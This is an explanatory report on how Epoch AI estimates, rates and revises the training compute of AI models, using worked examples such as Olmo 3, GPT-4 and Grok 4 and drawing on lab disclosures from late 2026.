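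Sending tokens to the right experts also takes chip time, which the formula leaves out. In experiments for *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), models with 32 experts took 1.69 times as many chip-hours as matched models with one expert, and average utilization fell from 35.7% to 22.0%. These were small models, and large developers may get higher utilization. Still, applying the usual 30 to 50% utilization to the chip-hours of a mixture-of-experts model will probably overstate its compute.

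#### Models built on other models

When a developer builds on an existing model, Epoch AI includes the base model's training compute in its estimate for the new one. Nvidia built Llama-Nemotron Ultra from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and Nvidia's reinforcement learning added less than 1%. This convention makes sense for measuring how much compute went into one model, but adding up the records of several models built on Llama 3.1 405B counts the same Llama run several times. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an Epoch AI newsletter, avoids this by counting each base model only once when totaling a company's training runs.

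### Reinforcement learning and other post-training

Until about 2024, post-training used so little compute that how it was counted hardly affected estimates. This changed with reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning. The model writes many long attempts at problems, and training then strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Both writing the attempts and training on them use compute.

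Denain and Wu count both pretraining and post-training in a model's final run. The database seems to be moving towards separate figures for each. A March 2026 version on DataHub, a site that hosts copies of public datasets, has a column for post-training compute alongside those for total and fine-tuning compute. Its file of frontier models also has columns for the base model's compute and for the compute used to generate synthetic data. Epoch AI has been slower to document how staff should fill in these columns. As of May 2026, the latest entry in the documentation's *Changelog* was from July 2025, and no entry mentioned reinforcement learning.

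The best guide to its practice is Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, which applies the same two methods to reinforcement learning:

- For Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, it counts tokens. Training had 90 steps, each with 64 problems and 8 attempts per problem. At about 10,000 tokens per attempt, a length read off a chart, that is 460 million tokens. Multiplying by 6 and by 14 billion parameters gives 4 × 10^19 FLOP, less than 0.01% of pretraining.
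- For Llama-Nemotron Ultra, it uses hardware. Nvidia reported 140,000 H100-hours, which at about 10^15 FLOP/s and 30% utilization is 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP.
- For DeepSeek-R1, it cites an earlier Epoch AI estimate of 6 × 10^23 FLOP and about 2 trillion generated tokens. That is around 20% of the compute for pretraining the base model.

The factor of 6 in the Phi-4 estimate covers training on a token but not generating it. Generation needs its own forward pass, at 2 FLOP per parameter, so 8 would be closer if the model trains on every token it generates. This correction is small, but the 30% utilization in the Nvidia estimate is a much bigger problem, as a model with better records shows.

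### A recent example: Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3, a family of open models, in late 2025 with its data, code and training logs. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe how they pretrained the version with 32 billion parameters on 5.5 trillion tokens. Counting gives:

6 × 32 × 10^9 × 5.5 × 10^12 = 1.06 × 10^24 FLOP

The run took 9.5 days on 512 H100 chips and then 35 days on 1,024, or 40,704 chip-days. The team reports a utilization of 41%, so with the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s the hardware method gives:

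40,704 × 86,400 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.41 = 1.43 × 10^24 FLOP

That is 35% more than the count, even though the developers published the utilization. The gap arises because the 41% figure describes utilization while training was running normally, when each chip processed 1,960 tokens a second. At that speed, 5.5 trillion tokens take about 780,000 chip-hours, but the run occupied the chips for about 977,000 because the reported durations include crashes and restarts. Utilization averaged about 30% over the whole period, so the default in Epoch AI's 2022 guide would have given a better estimate here than the developers' own figure.

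Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, broke down the chip-hours for each later stage of training. Combining their figures with the token counts gives the following for the reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think 32B:

| Stage | Tokens | FLOP, by counting | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion | 1.06 × 10^24 | 1,050,287 |
| Midtraining on selected data, two runs | 200 billion | 3.8 × 10^22 | 29,058 |
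| Training on long documents | 100 billion | 1.9 × 10^22 | 23,497 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning examples, two runs | 44 billion | 8.5 × 10^21 | 18,070 |
| Reinforcement learning | 18.7 billion | 4.8 × 10^21 | 95,900 |

The total is about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The table leaves out one short stage that took 661 chip-hours. Morrison and colleagues list 50 billion tokens for the long documents and Ettinger and colleagues list 100 billion, but the difference changes the total by less than 1%. The reinforcement learning row uses 8 FLOP per parameter per token.

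Reinforcement learning took 8% of the chip-hours but only 0.4% of the counted operations. Applying the standard 30% utilization to its chip-hours would give 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP, about 21 times the count, which implies a utilization of about 1.4%. Morrison and colleagues found that the chips that adjusted the model sat idle about 75% of the time while other chips finished writing attempts. The count is a little low if the model also wrote attempts that training never used, but that is unlikely to account for a factor of 21.

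Denain and Wu assume lower utilization for reinforcement learning but give two ranges, 5 to 20% in the main text and 1 to 10% in the appendix. Olmo 3 fits only the appendix range. At that utilization, Nvidia's 140,000 chip-hours would come to between 5 × 10^21 and 5 × 10^22 FLOP, well below the estimate of 1.5 × 10^23. One model is not enough to settle the right figure, and better-funded developers may waste less chip time. For now, an estimate of reinforcement learning compute from chip-hours could be wrong by a factor of ten even when the chip-hours are exact.

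### What the total leaves out

The 2022 guide advises against counting the trial versions that developers train while settling on a design, because someone reproducing the model would not need them and developers seldom report them.

Experiments and failed runs can use far more compute than the final run. They took 82.2% of the 8.3 million chip-hours behind the Olmo 3 family, according to Morrison and colleagues. The share was 68.5% for pretraining and above 90% for every later stage, where each final run is small and the team tried many variants. Denain and Wu reached a similar result from company finances. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024, and for 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over roughly the following year.

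Shares of chip-hours and spending aren't shares of FLOP. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so, as Denain and Wu point out, the same money buys fewer operations. Experiments would therefore make up a smaller share of FLOP than of spending, which would narrow the gap, although Morrison and colleagues cite the lower efficiency as a reason to think the gap would be even wider in FLOP.

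The total also leaves out compute used to generate training data with other models. Llama-Nemotron Ultra was trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, and Phi-4-reasoning on reasoning from OpenAI's o3-mini, which may be part of why their own reinforcement learning could be so small. The Olmo team used about 4.9 million GPU-hours on the Frontier supercomputer to generate data. Frontier has different chips, so those hours are hard to convert precisely, but Morrison and colleagues estimate that generating the data emitted 675 tonnes of carbon dioxide, slightly more than all the final training runs combined.

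These exclusions can change which of two models appears to have used more compute. The comparison in Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, a September 2025 newsletter, covers only final runs. OpenAI's spending on research compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

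## How is training compute estimated when developers publish almost nothing?

Both standard methods need numbers that the developers of closed models keep secret. Counting operations requires the number of parameters and tokens, and the hardware calculation requires chip-hours. For these models, Epoch AI's staff look for anything that narrows down a missing number, such as news reports about chips, an executive's remark about cost, the size of a known cluster, or the model's test scores.

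### Costs, clusters and remarks

A training cost is fairly easy to convert into compute. Dividing it by the hourly rental price of a chip gives chip-hours, which the hardware formula converts into FLOP. At $2 per H100-hour, which Epoch AI treats as the general industry price, and 40% utilization, $1 million buys about 7 × 10^23 FLOP.

Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP includes a short explanation for most of its estimates, several of which are based on training cost. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. From this, Epoch staff estimated between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP and recorded 3.4 × 10^25, close to the geometric mean. They estimated 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP for Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, using its known training cost and the prices of Scaleway, a company that rents out chips.

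Other estimates are based on a comparison with another model. Inflection, an American start-up, said that it had trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of the compute used for GPT-4. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, but staff entered 1.0 × 10^25 because the new model outperformed Inflection-2, which the company had said was trained with that amount.

When the evidence is mostly about timing and hardware, Epoch AI's staff often work with ranges. To estimate what OpenAI spent on GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, they assumed a training run of 90 to 165 days that "likely began in May, ended in September", and a price of $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour. Those two ranges alone make the highest cost estimate nearly four times the lowest.

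### GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing its size, its data or its hardware. Epoch AI's estimate is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and it comes from second-hand reports about the chips and the length of the run. Widely repeated reports from 2023 described about 25,000 A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days at roughly a third of their peak speed. At the A100's 16-bit peak speed, the midpoints give:

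25,000 × 95 × 86,400 × 312 × 10^12 × 0.34 = 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

Other guesses for the number of chips go as low as 15,000, which gives 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP with 90 days of training and 30% utilization. With 25,000 chips, 100 days and 50% utilization, the result is 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP. So if the reports are roughly right, the estimate is probably within a factor of two. The larger risk is that the reports are wrong, or that many of them repeat one source.

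Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as its example of a Speculative estimate, one that depends almost entirely on credible ranges for unreported quantities. Taken literally, the rating allows an error of a factor of 31 in either direction, from 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The bottom of that range is below Llama 2-70B, and the top is above any run Epoch AI has on record. Both ends are implausible given the chip reports, so the label is more useful as a warning about the type of evidence than as an interval for this model.

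Other estimates, such as the one for Inflection-2.5, rely on the GPT-4 figure. Epoch AI also supports its figure for Claude 3 Opus by saying that the model's compute was similar to GPT-4's. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, measured data centre capacity in GPT-4-scale runs, and expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 a month by the end of 2027. If GPT-4 took half as much compute as estimated, that count would double.

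### Reading compute off test scores

When the reports and remarks run out, Epoch AI falls back on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Models trained with more compute tend to score higher, so a score is weak evidence about compute. The Epoch AI guide to estimation sets out the procedure:

1. Collect models with known training compute, such as Llama 3 and Nemotron-4, and their scores on many benchmarks, such as MMLU (exam questions across dozens of subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).
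2. For each benchmark, fit a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, of score against the logarithm of compute.
3. For a model with known scores and unknown compute, find the compute at which each curve reaches the model's score. Epoch AI then takes the median across benchmarks.
4. Cross-validate by hiding the compute of a model whose compute is known, estimating it from the scores, and comparing.
5. Combine the result with whatever else is known, such as how many chips the developer had.

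The choice of curve comes from an earlier study in which Epoch AI found that average scores on MMLU and another test collection, BIG-Bench Hard, were fairly predictable from compute. In its simplest form, for a benchmark scored from 0 to 1, the sigmoid is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k* × (log10(compute) − *m*)))

Here *m* is the point at which models reach half marks and *k* sets the steepness. Step 3 runs the formula backwards:

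log10(compute) = *m* + ln(score / (1 − score)) / *k*

Estimates of compute from benchmark scores are more precise where scores rise steeply with compute. Denain found in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* that GPQA scores rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute above 10^24 FLOP. At that slope, a model that scores three points higher, perhaps through luck or better prompting, appears to have used 1.8 times as much compute. The error grows near full marks. A sigmoid is about a fifth as steep at 95% as at 50%, so three points there can correspond to a more than tenfold difference in compute. A benchmark that the best models have nearly solved is therefore of little use for estimating their compute.

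#### How well it works

Epoch AI published cross-validation results for models from three open-weight developers. For the last three rows of those results, staff withheld the whole Llama 3 family at once.

| Hidden model | Actual FLOP | Estimated FLOP | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 times too high |
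| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.1 times too low |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 times too high |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 times too high |

The average error is a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. That is better than one might expect from test scores alone, but it is based on only seven results. Two of the errors would have put a model on the wrong side of 10^25 FLOP, the list's threshold. Every hidden model comes from a developer that publishes its methods. The method is meant for closed models, whose developers may use quite different methods, so the true error is probably larger.

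The estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet can be checked independently against its reported cost. The scores suggested 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost about $50 million at the prices above. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the model had cost "a few $10M's to train".

GPT-4.5 fits less well. The list gives it 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, apparently also estimated from its scores. That much compute would cost about $90 million. But Epoch AI's September 2025 newsletter on GPT-5 used $200 million as an illustrative cost for pretraining GPT-4.5, and a footnote said Epoch AI expected the total to be slightly below the $500 million or so for xAI's Grok 4. Those sums would buy two to four times as much compute as the list shows, or more. GPT-4.5 was a very large model that did not score far above smaller ones, and the benchmark method would underestimate the compute used to train such a model.

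### Why these estimates cannot be used to study benchmarks

Epoch AI asks users to exclude benchmark-based estimates from any analysis of how compute affects scores, and its database has a field for the estimation method so that users can filter them out. Such an estimate is read off a curve relating scores to compute, so it lies on that curve by construction, or near it when staff take a median over several curves. Including these estimates makes the relationship look tighter without adding information about it.

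They would distort the study of algorithmic progress even more. Newer models usually score higher than older ones trained with the same compute, as Denain found for DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3. Researchers measure that progress by how far new models lie above the older models' curve of score against compute. A model whose compute was estimated from that curve lies on it, so it appears to show no progress.

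The same progress biases the estimates upwards. If a developer finds a recipe that reaches a given score with half the compute, a curve fitted to older models will overestimate its compute by a factor of two. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tried to measure the effect by training small models with the public recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44 times in six years, or nearly doubled every year. These were tiny runs tested on fairly easy questions, so the rate at the frontier could differ a lot.

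Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, provides a more extreme case. Its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that Magic's recipe matched the base model of DeepSeek-V4-Pro at predicting unseen text with about 50 times fewer FLOP. Anyone who had inferred the compute behind Magic's model from DeepSeek's results would have overestimated it by a factor of about 50.

Epoch AI limits the bias by fitting its curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. This worked for closed models of 2024, but the fit becomes outdated quickly. By the time of Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, Epoch AI no longer thought the curves were safe to use and left the compute field empty.

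Reasoning models cause a separate problem because they work through a long chain of steps before answering, which raises their scores by using more compute on each question. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning techniques cut the pretraining needed for a given performance roughly tenfold, so staff did not apply the method to OpenAI's o1 and o3 or to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Eight of the 33 models on the list have no figure, including these. Staff listed five of the eight, all language models, because they were probably at least as capable as models already on the list. The other three are video generators, OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3, which staff listed because they did better than Meta's Movie Gen, whose reported compute was slightly under 10^25 FLOP. Staff also counted the developers' large supplies of chips as evidence.

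### The largest known run

In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The estimate starts from the previous model, Grok 3, which Epoch AI puts at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP based on training time, available hardware and statements from xAI and Musk. For Grok 4, Epoch AI assumed how much xAI had scaled up and arrived at 246 million H100-hours. Epoch AI describes xAI's statements as often vague.

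Most other published figures about Grok 4's training are calculated from the chip-hours. Multiplying them by about $2 an hour gives the $490 million cost, and multiplying them by the power draw of the chips and the building around them gives 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Epoch AI also calculated the cost from the purchase price and depreciation of the chips, and again got $490 million. That supports the hourly price, but it doesn't test the chip-hours, because both calculations use the same number.

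The FLOP figure also seems somewhat high for the number of chip-hours. At full 16-bit speed, 246 million H100-hours would produce 8.8 × 10^26 FLOP, so 5 × 10^26 implies a utilization of 57%. The typical range of 30 to 50% would give 2.6 to 4.4 × 10^26, which is less than the figure for Grok 3. If much of the run was reinforcement learning, which tends to leave chips idle, the true number could be even lower.

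Nothing that Epoch AI published between early November and 3 December 2026 suggests that any later training run has been larger than Grok 4's. In that period it published a test of how well Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, two of the strongest models available, do real office tasks, but no estimate of the compute used to train either. Grok 4 is therefore still the largest run with a published estimate, though a larger run may exist without one. If the record had kept growing at 5 times a year since July 2025, it would now be near 5 × 10^27 FLOP.

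#### GPT-5 and its successors

Epoch AI gave no figure in the newsletter for GPT-5's training compute, but concluded that the model, released in August 2025, very likely used less than GPT-4.5. That would make it the first main GPT model to use less than its predecessor. Before reasoning models, developers typically spent about 100 times more compute on pretraining than on post-training. By late 2024 they had found ways to make post-training more effective, and tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. OpenAI could therefore beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller model. Scaling up post-training on a model of GPT-4.5's size would have required more experiments and more time, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors.

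The newsletter also predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. It argued that post-training compute had been growing about tenfold every four months and would soon make up so much of the total that it could grow only as fast as the total did. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 series models, but no published figure shows whether the prediction was right.

#### What the laboratories disclosed in late 2026

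On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published more about its pretraining than it had in years. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) released a measure of how well OpenAI's base models predict unseen text, and argued that developers should use it to compare models and set shared safety standards. The measure, log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to each token that actually came next, so lower is better. Pachocki plotted it against each model's date, but the chart did not show training compute. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wrote that he would "still love to see the same plot with training FLOPs on the x-axis".

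Outsiders cannot reliably infer compute from perplexity. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluator METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times faster. If compute alone had caused both trends, with each doubling lowering log-perplexity by the same amount, and compute had doubled every year before 2026, it would then have had to grow 128-fold a year. Better data and algorithms are a far more plausible explanation for most of the change, and nobody outside OpenAI can separate their effects from that of compute.

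The chart gives some support to ranking GPT-5 below GPT-4.5. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older, while GPT-4.5 was close to the much later GPT-5.5. He also notes that perplexity measures only pretraining, and that a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens may affect the comparison.

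Anthropic went further on compute on 4 December, when co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude. He said this when Kaplan (2026) released the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report, he said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some considerably less, and that these included models that had advanced the frontier. He attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the figure includes reinforcement learning.

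The statement gives a ceiling for "most" models without identifying any. Vladimir Nesov, who has published many compute estimates on the forum, replied to backslashN that it was consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. He had guessed 3 × 10^26 FLOP, counted in 8-bit operations, for the Claude Opus 4 series, but now thinks some of those models took less than 10^26. To fit the lower figure, he now assumes 16-bit instead of 8-bit training, lower utilization and less training data per parameter. Epoch AI's own estimate for the first Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, is 1.5 × 10^26, with a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. McCandlish's remark does not cover 2025 models, but it makes the lower half of that range look more likely.

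### What the gap does to the data

Epoch AI explains that the database's interactive chart shows only models with a figure to plot, so missing models are hard to notice. The chart shows nothing above Grok 4, possibly because training runs stopped growing in mid-2025. McCandlish's account makes this plausible, since it suggests that at least one leading developer found ways to improve its models without larger runs. But larger runs could equally have taken place without outsiders having enough evidence to estimate their compute.

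Missing compute estimates distort the data more for the largest models than for mid-sized ones. A model without a compute figure cannot be in the top ten that Epoch AI counts as frontier models. Smaller models with better documentation take its place, which makes the frontier look lower and, if secrecy is growing, makes its growth look slower. Epoch AI's projections of how many models will exceed a given amount of compute are also affected, because they use only publicly announced models whose compute its staff can estimate.

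Estimates of each laboratory's total computing power, such as those in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), can help a little because they set an upper limit on the compute of a training run. A developer that devoted all of its one million H100-equivalents to a single 90-day run at 40% utilization would reach about 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

Real runs are far below that limit, because developers use most of their chips for experiments and serving customers. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs at just under $10 billion for July to September 2026. At the prices used above, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, or 1.4% of that. A laboratory could therefore double or halve its largest run without visibly changing its total spending.

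Knowing how a laboratory divides its compute would narrow the range of estimates, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of its own allocation. Even with an exact split between training, research and serving customers, estimators would still need to know how many models shared the training compute and how much of it went to the largest.

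## How uncertain are the estimates, and how are errors corrected?

Jaime Sevilla, one of the volunteers who started the models database, said in episode 37 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2024) that filling it involves "a lot of guesswork". Epoch AI gives most records a confidence rating to show roughly how large the error could be. Outsiders have had little chance to check the ratings because developers of closed models rarely publish the true figures.

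### What the ratings mean

Each of Epoch AI's ratings stands for an interval that should contain about 90% of true values. The interval extends half an order of magnitude either way for Confident, one for Likely, and one and a half for Speculative. The table applies these intervals to an estimate of 10^25 FLOP. Its last column gives the 90% interval for the ratio between the training compute of two models with the same rating, assuming independent errors that follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

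| Rating | Possible error, either way | Interval around 10^25 FLOP | Possible error in the ratio of two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times | 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 | 5 times |
| Likely | 10 times | 10^24 to 10^26 | 26 times |
| Speculative | 31 times | 3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^26 | 130 times |

Comparisons between models are therefore less certain than the individual estimates. If two models both have Likely estimates and one estimate is ten times the other, there is roughly a one-in-eight chance that the model with the smaller estimate used more compute.

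On its main data page, Epoch AI describes Speculative records as accurate within a factor of 30 but omits the 90% confidence level, so it is easy to read the factor as a maximum error. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, writes that the estimates can be off by "as much as" a factor of 30, but under the full definition about one Speculative figure in ten should be off by more than that.

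Each record has one rating, set by the most uncertain of its training compute, parameter count and dataset size, ignoring empty fields. If a developer publishes only an exact parameter count, a guess at the compute makes the whole record Speculative, and a study of model size that excludes Speculative records loses good data. Conversely, a record with no compute figure can be rated Confident because of its parameter count alone. Epoch AI has a rating or other status for 3,535 models and a compute figure for 1,429, so at least 2,106 of those labels don't describe a compute figure.

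#### How staff choose a rating

A record is Confident if the developer reported the figures directly or staff could calculate them without assumptions. It can also be Confident if staff had to assume a utilization, because language models typically run at 30 to 50% and a wrong guess within that range changes the result by less than a factor of two.

Epoch AI rates a record Likely when its estimate is more ambiguous than a Confident one. Its example is MedBERT, whose unreported chip settings could change the estimate by a factor of four, which is too much for a Confident rating but well within the range for Likely. It rates a record Speculative when the estimate is built almost entirely from credible ranges for unreported quantities, as with GPT-4.

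The rule on utilization works well enough for pretraining but badly for reinforcement learning, where assuming the standard 30% overestimated Olmo 3's compute about 21-fold. For a model with much heavier post-training than Olmo 3, staff could follow the rules, rate an estimate Confident and still be off by more than a factor of three.

In its list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI uses a second set of labels for its estimates, High-precision, Low-precision and Speculative, without defining them. It labels the GPT-4 estimate Low-precision there, although its documentation uses GPT-4 as the example of a Speculative estimate. It labels the estimates for Grok 3 and Llama 4 Behemoth High-precision, even though the Grok 3 estimate depends partly on statements from xAI and Elon Musk, and Meta was still training Behemoth when Epoch AI's staff made what they call a preliminary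 estimate.

### How the ratings have changed

The same three words used to have looser meanings. In early 2024, Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* defined them by the type of evidence:

- Confident meant that the developers or other relevant sources had reported all the inputs, and staff had made no significant assumptions.
- Likely meant that staff had assumed some inputs, such as dataset size or training time, but had most of the key information and could easily compare the model with similar ones.
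- Speculative meant that the estimate depended on several assumptions that could be wrong.

These verbal definitions put no limit on the error, so one estimate labeled Speculative could have been off by a factor of two and another by a factor of a hundred. Epoch AI switched to 90% intervals on 19 June 2024, according to its public changelog. It is unclear from the changelog whether staff re-rated the older records, so some old labels may still reflect the verbal definitions.

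In their 2022 paper, Sevilla and colleagues allowed for errors of a factor of 2, which is narrower than today's best rating. They based that figure on comparing two estimation methods on a few papers. But both methods can be wrong even when they agree, for example if a paper misreports how long training took. The papers they compared were also unusually well documented, while many of today's largest models have almost no documentation.

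### Have the intervals been tested?

Epoch AI does not seem to have published a comparison of its ratings with figures that developers disclosed later. Such a comparison would be hard because none of the leading models in Ritchie's chart has a compute figure reported by its developer, and nearly all of those from the past year have no estimate.

When Epoch AI cross-validated the benchmark method, all seven estimates were within a factor of 10 and five were within a factor of about 3. That would fit a Likely rating but not a Confident one, though seven results can't show much about a 90% interval. If the interval were exactly right, all seven would still fall inside it about half the time, and it would take around 29 results in a row inside it to suggest that it was too wide.

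Epoch AI also uses a language model to classify which number format each developer used, and found that the classifications were wrong for about eight of 192 models (4%). Such an error could change a hardware-based estimate by a factor of two or more.

The nearest thing to a real test came in December 2026, when Anthropic's disclosure led Vladimir Nesov, in his reply to backslashN, to lower his guess of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for some of the Claude Opus 4 series. This tested his estimates, not Epoch AI's. An error of that size would just about fit a Confident interval if the true figures were close to Anthropic's ceiling, but would fall outside it if they were much lower. Among other changes, Nesov cut his guess at the training cluster from the equivalent of 50,000 H100s to 25,000, and his guess at the active parameters from 650 billion to 450 billion. We can't tell from one disclosed ceiling which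 of his assumptions was wrong. Epoch AI's own estimate for the first Claude Opus 4 remains untested because that model came out in 2025.

Developers could settle many of these questions quickly. Ritchie points out that they already have to know their training compute for regulatory reporting. *AI leaders say they want transparency*, a 2026 Our World in Data article by Bachler, Ritchie and Esteban Ortiz-Ospina, argues that companies should have to publish it. Even old figures would help, because a few dozen would be enough to check whether about nine in ten fall inside Epoch AI's intervals.

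### How staff find and fix mistakes

The fullest public description of Epoch AI's review process is in the Epoch AI guide from early 2024. Staff, contractors and volunteers could all propose models, and the database manager reviewed outside submissions before they went in. Epoch AI even paid people for finding missing ones. Reviewers worked through three steps:

1. Fill in any missing mandatory fields, which were little more than the name and date.
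2. Check whether the values look reasonable. Is the model much larger or smaller than its peers, or did it use much more or less compute than others from the same year?
3. Check the confidence rating, and verify the values more precisely when the rating is high.

Epoch AI did not expect reviewers to redo the whole calculation, though it advised them to check a new contributor's entries thoroughly. Comparing a model with its peers is a good way to catch a misplaced exponent, but not a mistake that also affects the peers, such as a utilization estimate that is wrong for every model of that year. The comparison may also make reviewers more suspicious of true outliers than of false values close to the trend.

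A new submission stayed "Unverified" until the manager reviewed it. Anyone who spotted an error in an existing record left a comment on the cell with their reasoning and, ideally, a better estimate. A staff member then decided which value was right, changed the cell and closed the comment. If nobody could supply a correct value, the record was marked "Wrong", a status Epoch AI introduced in July 2023. The public view of notable models left out Unverified and Wrong records. The manager also arranged occasional spot checks, and a script backed up the whole table to Epoch AI's own storage on the first of each month.

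Epoch AI's documentation is now split into shorter pages, with much more about estimation and much less about review. According to its *Database updates*, staff add models almost every day and fill in some values later, so a model may be listed for some time without a compute estimate. The pages on records, estimation, inclusion and updates don't mention a reviewer checklist, spot checks or a backup schedule, though Epoch AI may well still use all of these internally. The main data page asks readers to email staff about mistakes. Epoch AI still mentions statuses besides the three ratings. Notes on 1,690 records give the reasoning or evidence behind a value, so a reader can often check an estimate without help from staff.

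The shorter process has at least one visible gap, in the documentation itself. The estimation guide still has the wrong formula for convolutional networks.

### Changed definitions

Some numbers in the database have changed because Epoch AI changed what it counts. The citation test for a notable model was more than 1,000 citations in the 2024 guide and is more than 5,000 in the current inclusion rules, though the main data page still gives the 1,000 figure. A model whose paper has 3,000 citations and that meets no other notability criterion would be notable only under the older rule, so counts of notable models from different years are hard to compare.

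The 2024 guide had no cost threshold. The threshold is now 1% of the cost of the most expensive model, if that exceeds $1 million. With Grok 4 at about $490 million, the threshold is $4.9 million, but the main data page mentions only the $1 million figure. The 2024 guide gave costs in 2020 dollars and used the developer's own figure if there was one. Epoch AI now uses 2023 dollars and estimates cost from the wear on the chips plus energy.

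The cut-off for frontier models still differs between pages, with the top ten on the main data page and the top five in the field guide.

The public changelog records few of these changes:

| Change | What the changelog has |
|---|---|
| Ratings become 90% intervals | Recorded, June 2024 |
| Formula for training power draw | Recorded, May 2025 |
| Definition of a frontier model | "Clarified" in May 2025, with neither the old rule nor the new one |
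| Documentation covers all models, not only notable ones | Recorded, July 2025 |
| Citation test rises from 1,000 to 5,000 | Nothing |
| Cost test added | Nothing |
| Cost figures move from 2020 to 2023 dollars | Nothing |
| Changes to individual compute estimates | Nothing |

Epoch AI used to document its changes more often. The edit history in its 2024 guide has eight entries for the seven months up to February 2024. The current changelog has three entries in total.

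### Estimates that changed

Because the changelog leaves out individual figures, the revisions have to be pieced together from older pages and from Epoch AI's other work.

Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Google's largest model of late 2023, is the clearest example of a revised estimate. Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute seems to have been about 9 × 10^25 FLOP in February 2024, and the list of large models now has 5.0 × 10^25. Epoch AI says the current figure combines benchmark scores with what is known about the hardware. Adding a second type of evidence probably lowered the estimate.

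The hardware half of the estimate was sensitive to its inputs. Reports of how many chips Google used ranged from about 57,000 to 77,000. In one version of the notebook behind the estimate, the text gave a training time of three to six months, but the code used one to six months and produced about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Changing the code to match the text raised the hardware estimate to about 10^26 FLOP, a change nearly as large as the whole revision. The notebook also assumed 40 to 60% utilization, when Epoch AI's usual range is 30 to 50%.

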